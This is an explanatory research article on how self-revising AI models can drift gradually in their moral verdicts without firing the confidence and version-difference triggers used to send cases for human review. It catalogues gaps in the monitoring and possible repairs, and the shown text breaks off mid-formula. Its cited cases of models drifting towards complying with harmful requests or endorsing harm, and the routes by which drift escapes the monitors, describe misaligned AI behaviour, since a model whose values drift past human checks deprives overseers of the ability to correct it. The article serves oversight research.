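# Confident, Gradual Moral Drift in Self-Revising AI Models, and Why Uncertainty and Disagreement Checks Miss It

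## How a self-revising model is checked by selecting cases for human judgment

A self-revising model is an AI model whose next version learns from judgments that the current version produced. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, already train models on their own output to improve how they reason and follow instructions. When this method is applied to ethics, the model repeatedly decides which acts are wrong, reviews its decisions and learns from the result. People check a small part of this work, usually the cases where the model is unsure or where two versions of it disagree. A model could drift from human moral judgment a little at a time while staying confident, and these rules would then never select the cases where its judgment had changed.

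### The revision loop

Each round starts with a pool of cases, which are short descriptions of something a person did or might do. The model gives a moral verdict on each case, either as a choice (wrong or permissible) or as a grade, such as from 1 (harmless) to 7 (gravely wrong).

The model then reviews its own verdicts, for example by self-criticism or filtering. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods, includes a self-criticism procedure in which a model judges whether a behaviour is socially acceptable, looks for mistakes in its answer and answers again, up to three times, stopping early once its verdict and confidence are stable. In filtering, the model scores several of its answers and keeps the best. Developers of a self-revising model then train it on the resulting answers, which are now pseudo-labels, meaning that a model produced them and training treats them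 as correct. The new version receives new cases, and the process repeats. Some designs skip the training and give the next version the old verdicts as instructions or precedents.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind built a loop of this kind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small language model argue each one from five ethical standpoints, including Kantian and utilitarian ones. For every dilemma and standpoint, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs twice, once in each order. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The model judged its own arguments, so the judge changed with every training step, and no one told it which side of a dilemma was right.

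### Why people see only some of the cases

Twenty versions of a model that each judge 50,000 cases produce a million verdicts, far more than the number of careful human labels available. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites the scarcity of good labels as a limit on teaching models human morality. It also notes that annotators disagree about moral questions, so one reader per case is often too few.

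Someone has to choose which cases people judge, and researchers have long studied how to do this in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which asks people about the cases where the model is least certain. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates it with 400 points in two clouds. A simple classifier gets 70% of the remaining points right after learning from 30 randomly chosen labels, and 90% after learning from 30 chosen by uncertainty. Most of the random labels fall well inside one cloud or the other, where the classifier would have guessed correctly anyway, while the uncertain points lie along the border it has to find. On a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection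 and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

Both tasks have undisputed answers, and the classifiers are far simpler than a language model, so we can infer little about ethics from the size of the gain. The reasoning for selecting cases applies better to ethics, since a reviewer who confirms that torture for fun is wrong wastes effort without teaching the model anything.

There is also evidence that confidence can show where a model errs, even on matters of taste. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time when it gave its top confidence score, and about as often as chance when it gave a low one. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items from clinical-trial documents on which the model was least confident and upheld 35 of them. They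 also reviewed 24 items drawn at random from the rest and upheld all 24. This random audit covered confident items too, but it was small. If 5% of the confident items had been wrong, 24 draws would still have missed every error about 29% of the time.

Later work tries to use reviewers' time even better. *AURA* (2026) uses the labels that people have already checked to estimate how likely a person is to agree with each unchecked one. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates uncertainty about what people think of a case from uncertainty that arises because people disagree about it. More labels reduce only the first kind. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 annotators for whether one sentence follows from the other. Sending experts the pairs with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error per label than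 sending them the pairs with the highest total uncertainty, but picking the pairs with the fewest labels did as well. Moral cases probably involve more genuine disagreement, so selecting them by total uncertainty would keep sending reviewers back to the same controversies.

### Confidence, calibration and the triggers

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes three ways to measure it. The first is to look up the probability the model gave to a verdict word such as "wrong", since a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. The second is to give the model the same case many times, say twenty, and count how often the verdict recurs. The third is to ask the model how sure it is. These measures can differ, and studies disagree about which is best. According to *Same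 Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which one does best can depend on how they are compared, even when the model's answers stay the same.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that puts 70% on every answer and gets 70% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination matters more than calibration for choosing cases. If a model overstates every confidence by ten points, reviewers can raise their threshold by ten points and lose nothing, but no threshold helps when the wrong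 answers carry as much confidence as the right ones. Moral verdicts also have no answer key, so researchers usually use agreement with human verdicts as a substitute for being right, and both measures then depend on which humans they asked.

Two rules for sending cases to people follow from all this. Write $v_t(x)$ for the verdict of version $t$ on case $x$, and $c_t(x)$ for its confidence in that verdict. The low-confidence trigger sends the case to people when

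$$c_t(x) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 80%. The version-difference trigger sends it when

$$|v_t(x) - v_{t-1}(x)| > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ might be one point on the seven-point scale. Disagreement among several models provides a third signal. Settles describes it as query-by-committee: a few models learn from the same labelled data but embody different hypotheses, they vote, and people get the cases on which the vote is most divided. Committees of two or three have worked well. In a revision loop the members could be sister models that developers train side by side.

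Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to two places where researchers rely on a model's confidence without checking it. When a model writes training data, its confident errors are carried into the next round of training. When people select data by confidence, poorly calibrated confidence leads them to select the wrong items. Both problems arise when a self-revising model trains on its own output and sends cases to people only when its confidence is low. Calibration checks are also rare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and found calibration figures in none.

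### An example: deceiving patients for their own good

An invented model judges whether doctors may deceive patients "for their own good". In one case, a patient asks whether a scan showed cancer. It did, but the doctor says the results are unclear so that the patient can enjoy a daughter's wedding that month. Version 0 grades the lie 6.0 out of 7 for wrongness. In the critique step, each version rates arguments from kindness as slightly more persuasive than arguments from candour, and slightly more of them end up in the training data. Each new version grades the lie 0.2 points lower than the last, so version 20 gives it 2.0.

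All the versions put their confidence at 95%. With $\tau$ at 80% and $\delta$ at one point, neither trigger fires in any round, because confidence never dips and no two consecutive grades differ by more than 0.2, although the total movement is four points. Sister models from the same loop would probably lean the same way and outvote nobody. Nor is anyone likely to look at the case unprompted. It belongs to a settled domain, an area where the model is confident and people broadly agree, so that nobody reviews it. (Grades make this easy. A verdict in the form of a choice has to flip at some version, and whether a flip can escape both triggers needs a derivation.)

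Comparing version 20 with version 0 instead of version 19 would expose the change at once. For that reason, *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for self-improving models, measures drift from the first model. Developers can also compare the model with human judgment instead of version 0, using an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with recorded human verdicts that they keep out of training.

The drift in the example is gradual. If version 12 had dropped from 6 to 2 in one step, the version-difference trigger would have caught it. *Layered Mutability* (2026), which is about agents that modify themselves, treats drift that builds up across edits as the dominant failure and concludes that reviewing edits one by one is not enough. Better security would not help, because the drift happens without an attacker planting examples in the training data. A lie detector would not help either, because every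 version reports exactly the grade it arrives at and none knowingly hides that its verdicts have strayed.

The model might have been right to change. Suppose version 0 had been just as severe on a doctor who withheld a grim survival statistic because the patient asked not to hear it. Judging the doctor less harshly in a later version would look like moral progress, and a model that could never revise a verdict would keep its first mistakes. Drift is therefore any lasting change in a model's verdicts that the people it answers to have not endorsed, whether it is an improvement or a corruption. Comparing old verdicts with new ones can detect drift, but people have to look at the case and give reasons to judge whether the change was good.

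In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) separate these two tasks. They propose measuring the share of requests on which consecutive versions of a deployed system choose different outcomes, and they treat a difference as a reason to inspect, since the update may be an improvement. Their outcomes are kinds of action, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person, so a version that still answers but gives a new moral verdict would count as unchanged. They therefore recommend scoring the content of answers as well.

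### The 2023 agenda and the missing experiment

In 2023 Quintin Pope published a research agenda on "supervising AIs improving AIs", drawing on work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. It assumed that researchers will use their best models to build the next ones, so each model will shape the training of its successor. Pope thought improving models through data was riskier than improving them through better algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. In one of the agenda's examples, a model cleans up its own training texts. If it has a small bias against some group, it will tend to discard favourable texts about that group as implausible, and its successor will learn from a more hostile collection. Pope thought the same could happen with any mild preference or belief, and he listed deliberate data poisoning as a separate risk.

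The agenda also covers value drift over repeated self-training. Pope observed that training mostly teaches a model to satisfy people in a single interaction and gives it little feedback on whether it stays aligned over many rounds. Fixed test sets cover only the dimensions someone has thought to test. Pope therefore proposed sampling text from the old and new models, grouping it by content and looking for groups that come mostly from one model. If the new model wrote 90% of the positive statements about geese, training may have made it more favourable towards geese. The same method might reveal a cluster of excuses for lying to patients that no one had thought to test for. The agenda does not discuss how reviewers should choose individual cases, and it mentions active learning only as a neighbouring field.

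Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this failure, though one may exist, given how fast this literature is growing. Such a test would involve training a model for many rounds on its own moral verdicts, applying the triggers for human review, and counting how many of the cases with changed verdicts reached a person.

The closest evidence of such drift comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament. After training, the model changed its verdict less often when they reversed the order of the options in ambiguous moral scenarios (6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%), but its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. They warn that "consistency checks would hide this risk", since the model became steadier while getting slightly worse. However, this was one short training run of one small model, with no succession of versions and no triggers, and the loss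 of accuracy on fables was modest. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports a larger drop in a bigger model, whose accuracy on ethics cases with human labels fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after moral training. The drop came from changed yes-or-no verdicts, but it is not clear that the model was learning from its own judgments.

Work on repeated self-training has mostly measured things other than moral judgment. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained a model over many rounds to answer as it would have if a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", had been attached to the prompt. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, with no attacker involved. This is the kind of gradual change that is feared, but it was measured in refusals, which are cruder than moral verdicts.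 In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism mostly faded or held steady as models were trained on their predecessors' output. The traits grew reliably only when preference training continued on the same model from round to round. Drift is therefore not automatic, and it depends a good deal on the training method. The July 2026 post *Value Dynamics* followed repeated self-training in two small model families, but measured only their risk preferences and how they described themselves after training on insecure code. It lists moral judgment among the things to test next.

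## When verdicts can change without either trigger firing

In the invented case of the deceptive doctor, the verdict was a grade, and it changed without firing either trigger. A verdict of either "wrong" or "permissible" is harder to change unnoticed. If developers re-score the case at every version and set sensible thresholds, the two triggers together catch every flip, however gradual. A short derivation shows why, and its assumptions indicate where drift can still go undetected.

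### Why a yes-or-no verdict cannot flip unnoticed

Let $p_t$ be the probability that version $t$ gives to "wrong" for one case. The verdict is "wrong" when $p_t$ is above 0.5 and "permissible" when it is below, and confidence is the larger of $p_t$ and $1-p_t$. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, the low-confidence trigger fires when

$$1-\tau < p_t < \tau.$$

Let the version-difference trigger watch the same probability and fire when

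$$|p_t - p_{t-1}| > \delta.$$

Suppose an early version calls the act wrong and no trigger fires, so its $p$ is at least $\tau$. Suppose a much later version calls the act permissible, again with no trigger firing, so its $p$ is at most $1-\tau$. Somewhere between them comes the first version whose $p$ is below $\tau$. If that $p$ lies in the uncertain band, the low-confidence trigger fires. If it lies beneath the band, $p$ has dropped by at least the width of the band, $2\tau-1$, in a single step, and the version-difference trigger fires as long as

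$$\delta < 2\tau - 1.$$

The number of versions does not matter, and the same argument covers a flip from "permissible" to "wrong".

With $\tau = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which is twice the largest step that the version-difference trigger ignores. A case that starts at 0.95 and loses 0.05 per version reaches 0.75 at the fourth step and goes to a reviewer while the verdict is still "wrong". A case that drops from 0.95 to 0.10 in one version sets off the version-difference trigger. But the guarantee fails when the band is narrower than $\delta$. If a developer lowers $\tau$ to 0.6 to reduce the reviewers' workload, the band is only 0.2 wide, and a case can move from 0.62 to 0.38 in one version without setting off either trigger.

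The guarantee is only that a person receives the case. That person may not notice what is happening to it, and the guarantee does not cover verdicts that were wrong from the start.

Changes between released models are often big enough to fire the version-difference trigger. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two small open models, Llama and Qwen, 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Among the questions whose success rate reliably changed, the median change was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. One round of self-revision would probably move a moral verdict less than a full release moved these exam results, but a verdict that moves in small steps has to pass through the uncertain band.

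So confident drift that nobody sees is not inevitable. It can happen only if developers deploy the triggers in a way that breaks one of the derivation's assumptions, and there are at least five ways to do that.

### Settled cases that nobody re-scores

The derivation needs a value of $p$ for the case at every version, but developers may stop collecting it to save computing time. Suppose 35,000 of 50,000 cases start out with confidence above 95%, and the developers stop testing them after the first version. In any of those cases, $p$ can then fall from 0.97 to 0.03, at any speed, without either trigger firing, because $p$ is no longer measured. The developers still test the other 15,000 cases fully, so the monitoring looks thorough.

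Developers already shift their attention away from easy cases in safety testing. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI called its standard test for disallowed content saturated, because recent models scored close to perfect, and planned to stop publishing it. The documentation for GPT-5.5 describes the replacement as deliberately difficult, built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. This makes sense for measuring progress. OpenAI may well still run the old test internally, but outsiders can no longer use it to check whether new models still handle the easy cases correctly.

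Training a model on something other than moral dilemmas can change its verdicts on dilemmas that look settled. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models towards antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism, then gave them dilemmas in which the harmful act is wrong under both duty-based and utilitarian ethics. Endorsement of harm rose from 22.3% to 44.3% on average. Because the training aimed at bad character, this result is not evidence that ordinary self-revision has the same effect. The starting rate of 22.3% also suggests that these dilemmas were less settled for the models than in moral theory.

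This gap takes little work to close, because the derivation does not need a score at every version. It works equally well if the trigger compares each score with the last recorded one, since a flip between two scorings, however far apart, shows up as a jump across the band. Scoring the 35,000 settled cases at every fifth version takes 140,000 verdicts instead of 700,000 and delays detection by at most four versions. Reviewers do no extra work unless a trigger fires.

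### Grades that slide

Grades can drift without firing the version-difference trigger, as in the doctor's case, even when the threshold is much tighter than the one point used there. With a threshold of 0.3, a model can lower a grade by 0.1 at each version, and after twenty versions the grade has fallen by 2 points, say from 6 to 4.

The low-confidence trigger does not help when a grade drifts from 6 to 4. A model moving gradually between two verdicts, "wrong" and "permissible", has to pass through fifty-fifty, but a model giving grades can be as sure of a 5 as it was of a 6. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), moral ratings from a small GPT-4 model had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.14, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 for people's ratings, so a check for spread in the grades would have found almost none.

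Developers could fix part of this by setting a threshold on the scale, such as counting anything above 4 as wrong, and sending reviewers every case that enters the range from 3.5 to 4.5. A score that moves 0.3 at a time cannot skip that range, so the derivation holds again for verdicts that cross the threshold. This check still misses a slide from 7 to 5, and it also sends reviewers every case that started in the range.

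The other repair is to add up the small steps. Factories have long had this problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains that a chart that judges each measurement separately detects large shifts quickly, but detecting small ones calls for charts that also use past measurements. The usual choice is a cumulative sum, or cusum. After each version, the developer takes the latest drop in the grade, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, cites a 1976 result that a cusum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a chart that judges each measurement separately.

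According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides, the best allowance is half the shift one wants to catch. For drops of 0.1 that makes 0.05, so the total grows by 0.05 a version and passes a limit of 0.3 at version 7. By then the grade has fallen 0.7 points instead of 2. (A comparison with version 0 would catch this slide too.)

A small allowance makes the cusum slow to react to large shifts, as Bourazas notes, so developers would have to keep the ordinary trigger as well. Tuning is the harder problem, because settings that work on one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for decline in models over long conversations. Cusum rules developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on the first and 1 of 18 on the second. A plain threshold rule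 caught 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. In conversations with a full history, the decline began at the first turn, within the period used to define normal behaviour. A revision loop could have the same problem if the model drifts during the early versions used to set its baseline. But successive versions of one model are more alike than models from different companies, so the tuning might carry over better.

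### Alarms on totals

A developer might track the share of verdicts that changed since the last version, instead of following each case, and set an alarm at 2%. If 500 of 50,000 verdicts (1%) flip at each version, the alarm never goes off. After twenty versions, up to 10,000 verdicts (20%) may differ from the originals.

That maximum assumes that a different 500 cases flip each time. If the flips are random, some verdicts flip back and about 17% end up different. If the same borderline cases keep flipping back and forth, hardly any do. A small domain could still change all at once. If exactly 500 of the cases concern doctors who deceive patients, every one of them could flip in a single version without setting off the alarm.

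An overall score hides even more, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Llama's new version gained 1.6 points in Cacioli's test, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen gained 2.8 points while its results changed on 28% of the questions, although it had no more losses than shuffling the version labels would produce. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that the less an update improved a model overall, the more of its answers turned from right to wrong.

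The 1% example may understate the change between full releases. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports that scores on trustworthiness benchmarks moved by an average of 8.0 points between adjacent releases of open models, compared with roughly 2.2 expected from noise. Changes that large would immediately trigger a 2% alarm. Slow accumulation is more plausible in a loop of many small rounds.

Developers can close this gap by keeping the list of cases behind the total and counting changes separately for each domain. Abbas and colleagues advise running every update on both a persistent test set and a fresh one. *SAHOO* instead combines semantic, lexical, structural and distributional change into one index. Any such index may barely change even when a small domain changes a lot.

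Noise can add false changes to the list of flipped verdicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version of a GPT model gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. If moral verdicts were equally noisy, an alarm set at 2% would go off at every version, and the list for 50,000 cases would contain 1,400 to 3,500 flips caused only by noise. For the Llama pair, Cacioli found that comparing single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. Three runs per question would be enough for good reliability, but would take three times as much computation.

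### A fixed number of reviews

The derivation also assumes that someone reviews a case whenever a trigger fires, but reviewers usually have time for only a fixed number of cases. *PairAudit* (Tao and Jiang, 2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, formalizes this limit by sorting the $N$ cases from least to most confident. People review the first $H$ cases, and the remaining $N-H$ go unreviewed. The effective threshold is then the confidence of the last case reviewed, whatever $\tau$ the developer chose.

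Suppose reviewers can take 500 of the 50,000 cases, and the 500 least certain all have confidence below 55%. The uncertain band then shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55, so a case can cross it in one step without exceeding a $\delta$ of 0.3. For example, a case can go from 0.97 to 0.70 to 0.42 to 0.15. No step exceeds 0.3 and confidence never drops below 58%, so nobody reviews the case even though its verdict has flipped. The low-confidence trigger did fire twice under the original 80% threshold, but both times reviewers were busy with perennial controversies ahead of it in the queue.

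Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured what such a queue leaves out. Three small models answered numerical questions about company filings, and 5% to 19% of all their answers were wrong even though all eight reruns agreed with them. Reviewing the 20% of answers that looked least certain caught 32% to 38% of all errors, but only 7% to 25% of these unanimous ones. A random 20% would have caught about 20% of either. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) instead ranked answers by how much a review would help. A queue with room for 20% of the answers included nearly all the altered numbers but none of the errors about a claim's scope. A moral domain could fall below the cutoff in the same way.

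Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether low confidence or differences between versions could identify answers that turned from right to wrong in real updates of open models. When 10% of the answers could be checked, low confidence caught 40% of these errors in one mathematics comparison and none in one programming comparison, where a measure of the difference between versions caught 29%. Long answers like these are a poor match for moral verdicts because their confidence is averaged over every word. Multiple-choice questions are a closer match, and the new model's confidence was the best signal on them. Among questions the old model had got right, it ranked a newly wrong answer as more doubtful than a still-correct one 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, that fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is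 chance. Developers of a self-revising model have no answer key, so they cannot limit the check to questions the old model got right.

Part of the review budget therefore has to go to cases outside the queue. In Tao and Jiang's method, reviewers label pairs of cases, one from the queue and one from outside it that a second ranking flags as suspicious. If the cases from outside contain more errors, the method assigns them up to a third of the budget. The comparison used 5% to 7% of the budget, and the method raised corrected errors from 225 to 328 on one task and from 1,098 to 1,887 on another. In a control where the second ranking was bad, the method rejected it and lost about 23 corrections out of 1,120. The second ranking relies on links between related network records, and moral cases have no obvious equivalent.

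A simpler option is to review a random sample of confident cases. If 100 of the 500 reviews are used this way and 1% of the confident cases have drifted, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one drifted case at each version. If only 0.1% have drifted, the chance is about 10%. The sample would therefore reveal broad drift quickly, but at any given version it would probably miss a change confined to one narrow domain.

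### Cases that the model redescribes

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and they often begin by restating the case. Version 0 might restate the doctor's case as "a doctor lied to a patient about cancer" and put the probability of "wrong" at 0.95. Version 20 might write "a doctor timed bad news to protect a family occasion" and put it at 0.05. Given both descriptions, each version would assign 0.95 to the first and 0.05 to the second, so the drift is entirely in the choice of description. If the developers store and re-score descriptions instead of the original texts, neither trigger fires in twenty versions.

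van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much the telling matters. They took 2,939 dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a language model retell each from a different point of view while keeping the conflict the same. The retelling changed 24.3% of the verdicts of four other models. Trivial edits changed 7.5%, about as many as asking the same question again. The explanations also sounded slightly more confident after the retelling. Even for dilemmas on which a model almost always repeated its own verdict, the predicted chance of a flip across all the edits was 15% to 25%.

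Verdicts were more stable in clear cases. Those that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, compared with 54% for those that blamed nobody. Adding details to a description can also affect verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models became more willing to approve of breaking a rule when the description mentioned good consequences, vivid distress or a close relationship. The researchers controlled the descriptions in both studies. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's own descriptions drift over rounds of self-revision.

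For stored cases, the developer can fix this by keeping the original text and re-running the whole procedure on it, including the restatement. The move from 0.95 to 0.05 then counts as a change in one case, and the derivation applies again. A new case has no earlier score, so detection depends on the model's confidence and on when the developer measures it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right.

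Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show how confidence measured after reasoning can mislead. They studied models that answer questions about images. One model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence rose sharply as its reasoning approached the wrong figure. They conclude that after reasoning, an answer's probability mostly reflects its agreement with that reasoning. Agreement among ten fresh runs remained a good guide, since each run reasons anew. If version 10 uses the harsh description of the doctor in half its runs and the kind one in the other half, agreement drops to about 50% and the low-confidence trigger fires, even though each run is 95% sure. This method takes ten times the computing, and it works only while the descriptions still vary between runs, because the runs agree again once they all use the kind one.

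### What the repairs cost together

Most of these repairs take computing time. Running the full procedure ten times on 50,000 cases for each of twenty versions means ten million runs, though developers can reduce that by scoring settled cases less often. Reviewers' time is scarcer, and almost every repair uses more of it, because triggers that cover more cases also fire more often. If reviewers can check 500 cases per version, a model that disagrees with itself 2.8% of the time would produce 1,400 meaningless flips, almost three times as many as they can review.

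Better triggers can therefore close the gaps left by unscored cases, sliding grades, alarms on totals and, for stored cases, redescription, but closing the gap left by a fixed number of reviews requires more reviewers or fewer reviews of uncertain cases. A developer with too many alarms will be tempted to relax the thresholds instead, but the derivation limits how far they can be relaxed. With $\delta$ at 0.3, $\tau$ has to stay above 0.65, or even a yes-or-no verdict that the model re-scores at every version can flip without firing either trigger.

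## What published theory says about selecting cases by uncertainty

The derivation covers verdicts that start out right and flip later. A model can also be wrong about a whole group of cases from the first version that judges them, and so confident that no trigger ever fires. Active learning researchers call the underlying problem sampling bias. When a learner chooses which cases people label, the labelled cases gradually stop resembling the ones it has to judge.

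### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, gave a small example of the problem, and Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, later used it again to introduce what he considers the field's most fundamental challenge. Each case is a point on a line, and its right answer is either minus or plus. The cases form four groups, listed here from left to right:

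| Group | Share of cases | Right answer | Learner's final answer | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | minus | minus | minus |
| 2 | 5% | plus | **minus** | plus |
| 3 | 5% | minus in the left half, plus in the right half | minus in the left half, plus in the right half | **plus** throughout |
| 4 | 45% | plus | plus | plus |

(Bold marks the errors.) The learner can only use a threshold, answering minus to the left of some point and plus to the right. No threshold classifies every case correctly, because the pluses in group 2 lie to the left of the minuses in group 3. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies half of group 3, or 2.5% of all cases.

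The learner begins with a few random labels. Since 90% of the cases are in the two outer groups, these labels may well all come from there, and a threshold placed between them falls inside group 3. From then on, the learner requests the label of the case nearest its threshold, where it is least certain, and every such case is in group 3. It finds the exact point in group 3 where minus turns into plus, but it stays wrong about all of group 2, about which it is, in Dasgupta's words, "mistakenly confident". Its final error is 5%, twice the achievable rate, and even an infinite supply of labels would not reduce it.

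The outcome depends on which cases happen to be labeled first. One early label from group 2 would usually put the threshold in the right place, but ten random labels include none from that group about 60% of the time, and thirty include none 21% of the time. In a finite pool, the learner would eventually run out of group 3 and have to request labels for other cases. With 50,000 cases that could take 2,500 labels, and a revision loop keeps receiving new cases, so it may never run out. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse when cases vary in many ways instead of along one line, because there are more places where a troublesome group could go unnoticed.

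### The overlooked group as a settled domain

Suppose a model classifies lies by how selfish they are. Group 1 contains polite lies, such as praising a dull present, which people find permissible. Group 2 contains lies that doctors tell patients for the patients' own good, which people broadly agree are wrong. Group 3 contains bluffs in business negotiations, where people accept the milder half and condemn the rest. Group 4 contains frauds. The lies in Group 2 are hardly selfish, so the model places them far below its threshold and confidently classifies them as permissible.

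Each version then sends reviewers more cases of bluffing. The model's judgments about bluffing become very precise, but no reviewer ever sees a case of a deceived patient. The version-difference trigger does not fire either, because every version gives the same wrong verdict. The theory applies less directly to the earlier example of the deceptive doctor, because version 0 judged that lie correctly. It does suggest that once a domain has drifted through one of the gaps in the triggers, uncertainty sampling is unlikely to correct it.

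A language model is not limited to a single threshold. It could learn that doctors' lies are wrong while mild bluffs are not, and its earlier training may already separate the two. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether this prevents the problem. They trained a small language model to find hate speech against religious groups, starting from examples that targeted only Muslims. After 1,000 more labels, the model found 2% of the hate speech against other religions when the labeled cases were the ones it was least certain about, and 17% when they were chosen at random. On news articles, selecting by uncertainty did better, with 90% against 56% for random selection. Hate speech is closer to ethics than news topics are, but two datasets are too few to show how common the problem is.

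Because uncertainty sampling keeps returning to controversies, it can also leave easy questions unanswered. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves this with an example that has two regions of cases. In the hard region every answer is a coin toss, and in the easy region there is one right answer. A learner that selects purely by uncertainty asks about every hard case it meets. With a probability of at least one third, it gets no label from the easy region and has to guess the answer there. The easy region in the example is very small, so a wrong guess barely raises the total error. Moral controversies that split people evenly would act like the coin tosses. The proposed remedy is to let the learner abstain on such cases. A moral model could likewise record that people disagree about a question and stop asking about it.

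These results show that the failure is possible, but selecting by uncertainty often works on ordinary tasks. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared it with random selection on three public datasets. When the labels were correct, selecting by uncertainty improved balanced accuracy, averaged over the course of learning, by 1.09 to 1.77 percentage points. On one dataset, however, average precision fell even though balanced accuracy rose. *k-Volume* (2026) illustrates how selection can go wrong on the same kind of task. If the classifier's boundary is badly placed, the cases it is least certain about may be the only ones it already gets right.

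Selecting cases by uncertainty also makes it harder to check the model's confidence. If reviewers see only cases where that confidence is below 80%, their verdicts give no direct evidence about whether a confidence of 95% can be trusted. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a standard estimate of calibration is guaranteed to converge on the true value when cases are sampled randomly, but not when the learner selects them.

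### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

The learner in the four-group example goes wrong by settling on one threshold after a few labels. Any other threshold between the outer groups fits those labels equally well, and some of these put group 2 on the plus side. One repair is to keep every hypothesis (candidate classifier) that is still plausible and ask for a label whenever two of them disagree. The learner then asks about group 2, because the plausible hypotheses disagree about it.

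In its simplest form, this method discards any hypothesis that gets a label wrong, so it fails when no hypothesis fits all the labels. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) solves this by keeping every hypothesis whose error so far is within a margin of the lowest. The margin is wide enough that, with high probability, the best hypothesis is never discarded.

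When all the remaining hypotheses agree about a case, the learner trains on their shared answer as a pseudo-label. Dasgupta explains that a wrong pseudo-label does no harm, because it adds the same error to every remaining hypothesis and leaves their ranking unchanged. A self-revising model lacks this protection because it trains on the verdicts of one version, and other versions that fit the human labels equally well might reject those verdicts.

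The method can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. If a single threshold separates all the cases perfectly, a learner can find it by binary search, using about 20 labels instead of a million. The saving is much smaller when even the best hypothesis makes errors. If its error rate $\nu$ is large compared with the additional error the developer will accept, careful selection needs about $\nu$ times as many labels as random selection. For a moral model that could match people on at most 80% of cases, that would be roughly a fifth as many labels, which is a useful saving but not an exponential one.

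Computation is a bigger obstacle. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, noted that algorithms of this type had not yet been used in practice, partly because they typically have to list every hypothesis explicitly. Nobody can list every plausible setting of a language model's billions of parameters. A committee of sister models is a crude substitute because it covers only a tiny part of the plausible range.

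### Giving every case some chance of review

A second repair needs no list of hypotheses. In importance-weighted active learning, the learner asks about case $t$ with some probability $p_t$, which can be high for uncertain cases and low for confident ones. If people do label the case, it counts $1/p_t$ times. A confident case with a 1% chance of review therefore counts 100 times when it is drawn. After $T$ cases, the estimated error of a hypothesis $h$ is

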